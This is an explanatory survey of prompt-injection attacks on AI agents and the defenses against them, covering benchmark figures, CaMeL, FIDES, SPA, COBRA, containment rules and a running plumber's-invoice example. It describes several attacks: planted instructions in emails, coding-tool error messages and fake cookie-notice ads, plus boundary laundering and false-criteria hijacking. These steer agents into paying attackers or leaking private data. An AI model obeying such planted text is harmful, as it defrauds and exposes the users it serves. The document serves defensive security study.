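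With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, when it revealed all three in one response. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have resisted longer partly because its attacker was weaker.

### Public competitions and laboratories' own figures

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions where participants write injections against leading models. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers to build a benchmark from the early 2026 competitions, removing duplicates and keeping attacks that worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI's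 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Most other developers' models scored between 24% and 53%. The ranking is approximate because OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic left out its injection-specific protections. Models that participants targeted in the competitions also do worse because some attacks were tailored to them, and Anthropic reports only models that were not targets.

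The attacks in this benchmark are fixed, and the figures depend on which ones it contains. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the test to have an older model answer some requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

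Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker are less reassuring. The attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Against Fable 5.1, the success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. In February, VentureBeat had reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment.

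Anthropic also tested a second layer, classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. These reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21% of attempts against Opus 5 and 12.80% against Fable 5.1. The attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of them against Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Shade trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. That caveat is fair for a company's private setup but weaker for an off-the-shelf assistant, which an attacker can buy and practice on.

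Every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 test went through the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests flagged by a classifier meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, but the classifier determined which requests those were and may have diverted the harder ones. The safeguard against misuse left an easier path for prompt injection, as can happen with safeguards in programs that mix C and Rust.

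Progress is clearest in computer use. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt without safeguards and in 57.1% with them, which match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In September, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded at least once in two scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in one against Opus 5. In web browsing, Fable 5.1 was tested in 110 environments with ten attempts each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, and with Anthropic's full set, none did. However, red-teamers had developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and had not adapted them to the newer model or its safeguards.

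OpenAI's internal tests show a similar decline. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of queries against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold drop. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so this result measures resistance to a kind of attacker used in Astra's training. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks, which came from people outside OpenAI, fell by a factor of about three.

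NIST's attacks on a 2024 model succeeded on 57% of single attempts. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeed against Fable 5.1 on 0.1% of single attempts, while Shade succeeds on 0.07% in computer use and 57% in coding. The tests differ too much to plot as a trend, but they suggest that reused attacks have become much less effective, while an attacker with time to practice can still succeed often in some settings. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

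### Different embeddings for instructions and data

A more ambitious proposal changes the model's architecture. A language model first converts each token *t* into a vector *e*(*t*), called its embedding. Normally the embedding doesn't depend on who wrote the token. Instructional segment embeddings, proposed in 2024, add a learned vector *s*(*r*) for the role *r*, so that the model receives

*e*(*t*) + *s*(*r*).

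ASIDE, a 2025 design, rotates data embeddings by 90 degrees and leaves instruction embeddings unchanged. It groups the coordinates into pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The rotation is fixed, and developers then fine-tune the model to use it.

In both designs, ordinary code in the surrounding program assigns every token's role, so nothing in the plumber's email can give its words the embedding of an instruction. This eliminates forged role markers as a way to change a token's label, provided that the program knows where each text came from. The label is also attached to every token in a passage, whereas conventional markers appear only at its start and end.

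Training determines what the later layers do with the label. Attention still mixes the vectors of the email with those of the request, and no component prevents the mixture from producing a payment call. Non-executable memory needs both a mark on each page and a processor that refuses to run marked pages. These designs supply a reliable mark, but training only makes the model tend to treat marked text as data. They make the separation easier to learn but don't enforce it. The inseparability theorem doesn't cover these designs, but that doesn't establish that they are safe.

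Text can also lose its original label. If the model copies a planted sentence into its own reasoning, the copy becomes the model's text and may carry a more trusted label. If the user pastes a web page into her request, the program labels the page as hers.

Even perfect obedience to the labels would not stop an attack that contains no command. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) left the model's task unchanged but planted false criteria for carrying it out, such as a claim that only emails with active links count as spam. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a conventional combined injection changed the verdict on every email the model had classified correctly, but adding a defensive instruction to the prompt reduced this to 64.2%. The same instruction reduced the success rate of the false criteria only from 92.7% to 86.9%. Liu and colleagues say that such attacks can also bypass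 StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to resist a change of task. An attacker may need only a false criterion to manipulate the recruiter's CV-scoring software.

### What the mitigations cost and what they are worth

Prompt marking, training and injection classifiers are all mitigations because they don't meet the conditions for class elimination. Each is meant to enforce a rule, roughly that planted text must not direct the agent, but none enforces it on every input, and nobody can list the inputs on which it fails. Most of them add friction, because the attacker has to try more wordings. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on hiding. Two defenses do eliminate a narrow class of attack. Removing reserved tokens from data stops forged markers, and an exact-match output filter stops verbatim copying.

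These defenses can also make the agent less useful. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 defenses into 65 stacks and tested them on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without any defense, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and static attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. Delimiters combined with a filter on the available tools cut the attack rate to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of its tasks. A stack of four other defenses cut the attack rate to zero, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, and an agent that does so little is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

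Most of the lost tasks failed because the defenses interfered with each other. In 30 of 38 failures, one defense had removed or rewritten something that another needed, or their restrictions together caused a refusal. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each complete stack, the attack success rate was 8.0% for both. The heavier stack had lost nearly all its usefulness without gaining any protection over the lighter one against an attacker who knew its defenses. Repairing the handoffs between those defenses raised task completion to 35%, and static attacks still never succeeded.

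The mitigations have been useful mainly against attackers who reuse old texts or get few attempts. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defense because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. A fraudster who sends invoices with the same hidden text to thousands of unknown assistants is much closer to this kind of attacker than Shade is. Shade is more like an attacker who has chosen one company's payment assistant, knows which product it runs on and can rehearse on a copy.

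## Separating planning from untrusted data

An attacker who can test attacks on a copy of the invoice assistant will probably find wording that gets past its training and filters. Another kind of defense decides which tools the assistant may call, and does so before any model reads untrusted data such as the plumber's email. Ordinary code then enforces that decision. Among current defenses for agents, these designs come closest to eliminating a class of attack, but they make agents less capable.

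### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as $VAR1.

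Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model never receives the email's text, so anything planted there can't change which tools it calls.

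This design depends on keeping all free text from the quarantined model away from the privileged one. Willison allows an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list, such as an email's category. He calls his solution "pretty bad". Developers have to build every feature around the rule, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. The summary can still deceive the user, for example by persuading her to paste encoded private data into an attacker's website.

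### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this requirement with current language models, so they describe six ways to build agents with more limited capabilities.

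| Pattern | Rule | What planted text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool result | Reacting to results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any untrusted text arrives | Change what those calls contain | Adding a step later |
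| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Passing free text between steps |
| Dual model | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Change the text behind the name | Choosing actions by what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before any untrusted text arrives | Change values inside the program | Handling cases the program doesn't foresee |
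| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt after turning it into a query | Distort the query | Referring back to the prompt |

Context minimization defends against text planted in the prompt itself. If a customer asks a sales chatbot for a car quote and adds a passage meant to extract a large discount, the system removes the passage before the model writes its reply.

The patterns differ in how much an attacker can still do. With plan-then-execute, an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss commits in advance to reading the calendar and writing to that one address. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can't add a recipient but can rewrite the whole message. Map-reduce is stricter. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An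 attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

### How CaMeL would pay the invoice

Keeping the privileged model away from untrusted text doesn't protect the values that pass through its plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) illustrates this gap in his earlier design with a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested in a meeting. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model's plan, though correct, sends the document to the attacker.

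CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", closes this gap. Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the plumber's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = find_email(sender="plumber", day="today")
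bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email, Bill)
send_money(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The quarantined model's answer has to fit `Bill`, a format with two fields. An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also records where each value came from and who may see it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these records as the value's sources and readers. The email's source is the plumber's mailbox, and its readers are the plumber and the user. Because the interpreter computed the account number from the email, the number inherits both records.

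Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their records, and returns either "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A sensible payment policy requires the account number to come from the user or from her list of approved payees. This number came from an email, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the user about it. If the plumber is already an approved payee, the privileged model can write a better program that takes the account number from the list and only the amount from the email.

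### What the guarantee covers

Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the descriptions of the tools, *x* all the untrusted text and *P* the program. The privileged model never receives *x*, so for any given *q* and *d*

Pr(*P* | *q*, *d*, *x*) = Pr(*P* | *q*, *d*).

The interpreter runs only calls that appear in *P*, so untrusted text can't add a call, however persuasive it is. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, after the defense for C programs. As in C, it confines execution to permitted paths but doesn't choose among them. Untrusted text can still affect the values passed to a call, the branch taken at each condition, and how often a loop repeats. If the user asks the assistant to pay all of today's invoices, the program contains one payment call inside a loop, and three fake invoices make that call run three more times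 unless a policy prevents it.

This design meets the conditions for eliminating unrequested tool calls as a class because the rule is explicit, the interpreter applies it to every call, and the exceptions are few. The protection requires that the interpreter has no relevant bugs, that the tool descriptions are trustworthy, since the privileged model reads them, and that the user does not paste an attacker's text into her request. None of these conditions requires a model to resist a planted instruction.

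### The four effects of the plumber's email

CaMeL's design blocks the first effect, a tool call the user didn't request. The planted sentences contain an instruction to forward three bank statements, but the program has no call that does this, and the model that reads the sentences has no tools.

Protection against altered arguments depends on the policy. Without one, CaMeL would pay the attacker, because the quarantined model can return any account number. With the policy above, the attacker's number can only trigger a question to the user. The amount is harder to protect. Nikolaou and colleagues give, as one example, a rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule is safe, but it would block payment of every invoice that arrives by email. A policy that caps the amount would let the assistant pay these invoices, but the attacker could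 still raise a $400 bill to the cap.

The third effect is a leak through a permitted channel, such as a receipt to the plumber that includes the user's balance. Suppose the program gives the quarantined model both the email and her account record to write the receipt from. Only the user may read the account record, while she and the plumber may both read the email, so a text computed from the two has the readers

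{user} ∩ {user, plumber} = {user}.

A policy that checks recipients against permitted readers will then block the receipt, whether or not it contains the balance. The receipt will be sent only if the program builds it from less private data or someone has written an exception.

False content can still reach the user. If she asks what an email says, the program displays the quarantined model's answer, including any false phone number for her bank. The interpreter's records only allow the system to show where the number came from.

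### Results on AgentDojo

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system solved 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, later ran an adapted form of CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw's own system completed 59. CaMeL may not perform at its best when adapted by a competitor, so 30% is probably a low estimate. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that four capable models with no defense completed between 73% and 89% of the same tasks.

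Zero successes in 629 attempts is weaker evidence for CaMeL than it looks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 without CaMeL on 949 attack cases in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, and none of those attacks succeeded either. Most of the attack texts are old, and a recent model can resist all of them without any security guarantee. The reason to expect CaMeL to withstand an adaptive attacker is its design. Even *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, accepts that fixing the actions in advance removes "any opportunity for injections to influence control flow", but it objects that such agents lose the flexibility that makes them useful.

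CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

CaMeL loses some of its usefulness because its privileged model must write code for data it can't see. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but the privileged model has to know the structure in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output to every tool before CaMeL performed reasonably. Stronger models lose less under this restriction. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

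### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the request coming from a trusted user, but in a team of agents, the request often comes from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2 without data policies, and asked the team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker had planted a command in the applicant database.

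The coordinating agent got the records from a database agent and had its quarantined model summarize them. It then put the summary into a message telling a notification agent what to send. The planted command never reached the privileged model of either the coordinator or the database agent. But the notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so the command reached its privileged model, which wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The system carried out the attacker's command even though each agent followed a plan derived from its own instructions.

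Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, there is some user request for which untrusted data changes the plan. The proof makes the mild assumption that agents can pass tool results on in their messages. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. All the attacks that still succeeded were cases of boundary laundering.

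The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any message whose instruction field depends on a tool result, and it passes the records of sources and readers to the next agent. No attack succeeded with multi-CaMeL in place, and the additional loss on AssetOpsBench averaged 3.2 points. Boundary laundering resembles the weakness of programs that mix C and Rust.

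### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan the whole task in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop, in which a model chooses each tool call after the previous result. Every value in FIDES has a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. A value computed from several others is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read it.

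FIDES checks two policies before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data. It may send information only to people permitted to read it. If an untrusted email from a plumber entered the model's context, FIDES would treat everything the model decided afterwards as untrusted and block any payment. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted fields with variable names and leaves trusted ones visible. The model can read a variable's contents if it has to, but it can then no longer make consequential calls.

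The planning model can use a variable's hidden text without reading it by asking a quarantined model a question whose answer must be yes or no, or one of *k* listed options. The answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits, too few for a planted instruction, and a policy can allow decisions based on it. For example, the agent can learn that an email requests a meeting and create a calendar event without its planning model reading the email. An attacker can still make the quarantined model give the wrong answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

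In those tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With its policies switched off, FIDES still let 21 through, because nothing stopped the model from reading a variable's contents and then continuing to act. With the policies on, none succeeded, after Costa and colleagues excluded three cases that the benchmark misjudged. The ordinary agent completed about 82% of tasks and FIDES about 52%, averaged over the four environments and weighted by their number of tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel environment from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss in task completion came from GPT-4o's difficulty using variables.

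### Labels that survive from one day to the next

A user might ask for the details of an invoice on Monday and say on Tuesday, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner needs some information about Monday's result to identify the invoice, but showing it the stored text would expose it to any instructions injected there.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, solve this by storing each result together with its label and showing later planners only a description of what the result is. The planner can refer to "the account number on the Acme invoice" without seeing it, and the number is still marked as untrusted on Tuesday. SPA's plans consist of just six kinds of step, so a checker can follow the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *t* only if

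*C*(*s*) ⊑ *C*(*t*) and *I*(*t*) ⊑ *I*(*s*),

where *C* is the level of secrecy, *I* is the level of trust, and ⊑ means "no higher than". The destination must be cleared for data this secret, and the data must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

SPA also labels decisions. If a payment happens only when the plumber's email says that the work is finished, the payment inherits the email's untrusted label. The checker rejects it even if the user typed the account number and the amount herself. A check on arguments alone would miss this influence. With the labels on, attacks on AgentDojo never succeeded, and attacks on a version with several linked requests succeeded 0.2% of the time. However, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell from 53% to 29%. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to plans that use outside information in a sensitive action,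 which many legitimate tasks require.

### Steering between the branches of a fixed plan

Planning is harder for an agent that works through a screen, because the privileged model has to specify clicks in windows it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL by having the privileged model write a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. During the task, a quarantined vision model looks at the screen and reports which situation has arisen. The resulting plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs.

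The adapted system, CaMeL-NOVA, retained up to 57% of the performance of an unrestricted agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. It retained 28% when only the first attempt counted. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A similar adaptation of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

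With so many branches available, an attacker doesn't need to add an action. Foerster and colleagues built an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The program is written to click on any cookie notice, so when the vision model mistakes the advertisement for one, the program follows its plan and the click opens the attacker's website. They call this branch steering, and it corresponds to attacks on C programs that use only the destinations that control-flow integrity permits. They tried comparing the vision model's output with the page's underlying code and using a second vision model to confirm it, but attacks got past both checks.

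In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks on 74 cases. The attacks succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent and 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection. CaMeL-NOVA runs without data policies. A policy can restrict calls to a payment tool, but clicks are harder to restrict because a click at certain coordinates might open a preview or send the money.

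Their own system, COBRA, moves the check to the network. A click that approves a loan makes the browser send a web request to an address for approving loans, and ordinary code can compare that request with a list of what the current branch allows. The planner writes the list before receiving any untrusted text. None of the 199 attacks in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on harmless tasks. The researchers designed the benchmark around COBRA's components, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four older benchmarks.

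The cases COBRA missed show the limits of such checks. COBRA needs a description of each website's operations, and without one it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In one of the older benchmarks, all 14 attacks that misused a site the agent was already allowed to visit succeeded without the descriptions and failed with them. Two other attacks depended on the meaning of free text in a permitted request, which COBRA can't judge. It also can't enforce a price limit if the price appears on the screen but not in the request. Nor does it establish whether the cookie notice was real. If the agent takes the wrong branch by mistake, COBRA only limits it to the actions that branch allows.

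### Side channels

A side channel carries information through the agent's observable behavior instead of the data it sends. Suppose a program checks the user's bank balance and books a restaurant only if there is enough money. The booking contains nothing private, but the restaurant's owner can infer something about the balance. Labels on the arguments don't stop this. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES guarantees only the absence of direct flows and does not cover the order or timing of tool calls. Preventing every indirect flow would in practice mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive.

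*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a related criticism of CaMeL's use of Python, arguing that the language's exceptions, dynamic types and ability to inspect its own code make it hard to analyze where information can flow. For instance, an error that stops a program can reveal something about the value that caused it. CaMeL's interpreter partly addresses this problem by accepting only a restricted part of Python, and SPA addresses more of it by limiting the planner to six kinds of step.

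A side channel also usually reveals much less data than the direct leak it replaces. A branch reveals about one bit each time it runs, and the attacker can't add branches to the program. This makes it a poor way to steal three bank statements, though it may be enough to steal a PIN. The defense therefore eliminates direct leaks that violate its policies but only mitigates indirect ones.

### Wrong policies

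CaMeL's protection of arguments and private data is only as good as its policies. Girrens and Wang point out that someone has to write a correct and complete policy for each tool, whereas SPA applies one rule everywhere. But SPA's operators still have to label how secret and trustworthy each tool's inputs and outputs are, and a wrong label does as much harm as a wrong policy.

A model can write the policies from the user's request. An attacker can't influence these policies but can benefit from mistakes in them. Zingrillo and colleagues compared the constraints that COBRA's planner wrote in 30 cases with ones they had written by hand. The planner's constraints were right in 28 cases, blocked a legitimate operation in one, and permitted an unauthorized operation in another. One dangerous error in 30 is tolerable for a restaurant booking but not for a payment, where a fixed policy written by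 the bank would be safer. A different weakness is that CaMeL detects a violation only when it reaches the forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with a checker that examines every path through the program before the program runs. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring a confirmation before a certain action.

A policy is much like an unsafe block in Rust. Each marks a small, known place where the guarantee depends on human judgment, and experts can review it once and reuse it. Rust has the easier problem, because an unsafe block must respect the same rule in every program. But whether an assistant may email a tax return to a certain address depends on the user and what she wants that day.

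### Approval fatigue

When the system can't decide from a policy whether to allow an action, it asks the user. The CaMeL paper, in a passage Willison quotes, admits that this burdens users and that fatigue is hard to avoid. In 2023, Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, which would make approval useless as a safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

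An assistant that tracks the source of each value can ask the user fewer questions. It doesn't have to ask about a payment to an approved payee, and when it does ask, it can show that the account number came from an email. But to check a new plumber's account number, the user would have to phone the plumber, and most people in a hurry won't do that.

Asking the user for a missing value, such as an account number, may work better than asking for permission, because the user has to get the value from somewhere. In a small test by Zingrillo and colleagues, COBRA stopped to ask about a value that the request hadn't specified. When a simulated user supplied the value, the agent completed 10 of 11 harmless tasks, and none of 11 attacks succeeded. When the user instead told the agent to use the record on file, it completed none of the tasks, and again no attack succeeded.

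User approval is a weaker safeguard than the review of unsafe blocks in Rust. A reviewer examines the code before release and has time to think, whereas a user has to approve each payment while it is waiting.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests can't be turned into a program in advance. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of calls could solve them regardless of the data. By their percentages, 20 of the 97 tasks need a plan that depends on what the agent reads, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and FIDES deliberately blocks these because its policy can't distinguish them from attacks.

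Restricted answers and prepared branches make some of these tasks possible if the planner can list the alternatives. It usually can't when an agent is writing software. The agent runs a test, reads the error message and decides what to do next, and the possible repairs are practically unlimited. In *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker controlled one component of a project, such as a server that the agent's code had to contact, and put instructions into that component's error messages. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials across five models, and about 60% of the time against two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

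The instructions worked because they arrived where the agent expected guidance. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same text succeeded in 8.9% of trials when it was in a static debugging file and in 93.3% when it was returned in response to the agent's own action. An agent that ignored such responses couldn't debug anything. Fu and colleagues suggest tying each message to the authority of the component that sent it, so that a server can report its own state but can't cause changes to the developer's files. This rule fits the mechanisms of CaMeL and FIDES, but Fu and colleagues leave its design to future work. It would have to distinguish an attack from a legitimate error message about a problem that does require changing a local file.

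The largest difference from Rust is the scope of the exceptions. Rust keeps exceptions to its safety rules in small, marked blocks. But if a developer lets a coding agent's planner read error messages and act on them freely, an attacker may control every later decision in the task.

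## Limiting permissions, data access and outbound channels

Containment limits what a successful attack can reach or do. Suppose the plumber's email gives an attacker complete control of the model in the invoice assistant, but the payments tool can't send more than $500 a day. The attacker can still make the assistant lie, forward emails or pay out up to $500 a day, but can't empty the account overnight. Training and filters are meant to prevent the takeover, and CaMeL keeps the email away from the model that plans the tool calls. Containment rules out some of the consequences if a takeover still happens.

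The Record quotes David C, who writes for the British agency NCSC, as saying the best one can hope for is "reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks." Mitigations reduce the likelihood, while containment reduces the impact. To judge the impact, the NCSC suggests considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Browsers have long contained memory corruption in this way. Chrome runs web pages in separate operating-system processes with few permissions. An attacker who exploits a bug in one of these processes controls it, but needs another flaw to read the user's files. Site Isolation also gives each website its own process, so a hijacked page can't simply read the memory that holds the user's banking page. Agents are harder to contain because the invoice assistant needs the user's email and bank account to do its job, whereas a web page seldom needs her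 files.

*Conflux* (2026), a defense for agents inside organizations, explicitly aims for containment. It argues that no control outside the model can prevent injection in general without also stopping the agent from processing untrusted information. It therefore tries to prevent privilege escalation, in which someone's text makes the agent do something that person has no right to do. The system records whose information contributed to a decision and allows the action only if the company's access rules permit it for all of those people. An instruction planted in a colleague's report can then trigger only actions the colleague could have taken. Like the similar rule that David C favors, this suits a company better than a household, because colleagues have accounts and permissions.

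### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A connector that lets agents use GitHub had all three. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read the user's private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code.

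Willison lists well over a dozen products with leaks of this kind. Vendors fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel, which left the model as easy to inject as before. Closing every channel is difficult because so many tools can send data out. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Willison describes how a poisoned web page made the agent collect passwords and code, then send them out by having a second agent open a malicious site in a browser.

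Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harms. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule's inclusion of actions that change state, because the trifecta covers only data theft and an agent can also delete files or move money.

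Removing any one property from the invoice assistant prevents some harms and leaves others.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Harm prevented | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from approved senders | Instructions in strangers' emails | Instructions sent from the plumber's hijacked mailbox |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It has no access to the user's bank or past mail | Stolen statements and unauthorized payments | Deceptive messages to other people |
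| Changes and communication | It only prepares payments and emails for the user to send | Payments and messages she hasn't approved | False answers, and bad drafts that she approves |

Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe when the agent has no private data. Willison disagreed in a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, writing that this combination can still cause harm and that an exception for it would complicate the rule. Meta also says that the rule doesn't prevent lesser effects such as misinformation, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

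Agents can satisfy the rule in different ways. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant has to ask before every booking, while a research agent browses freely in a browser with none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent works on live systems without constant approval, but filters its input according to who wrote it. An agent may also browse the web and then open internal data, provided it has permanently lost its ability to communicate. Paying the plumber's invoice requires an outsider's email, a bank account and a transfer, so under the rule somebody has to approve the payment.

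### Controls enforced by code and controls that need judgment

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. For example, ordinary code can enforce a rule that a payments tool pays only approved payees, or that an email tool can read today's mail but not last year's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized.

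A network allow-list works the same way for outbound connections. Code outside the model blocks every destination that isn't on the list. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that has the operating system's kernel enforce such lists from the moment an agent starts, so the model can't override them. OpenClaw, an agent program, runs its tool calls in separate containers only if the user turns this on, and its documentation says the container is not a perfect security boundary. An allow-list restricts only where data goes, so if it includes a site where anyone can publish, such as GitHub, a hijacked agent can post the user's secrets there.

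Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* how Google applies Site Isolation to agents that use a browser. For each task, a gating function decides which websites the agent may read and on which it may also click and type. The browser can withhold content from all other sites, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. An agent hijacked while shopping for T-shirts then can't open the user's webmail. The gating function still relies on a model to decide which sites are relevant. That model receives no web content, so planted text can't reach it directly, but the model can make mistakes. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type.

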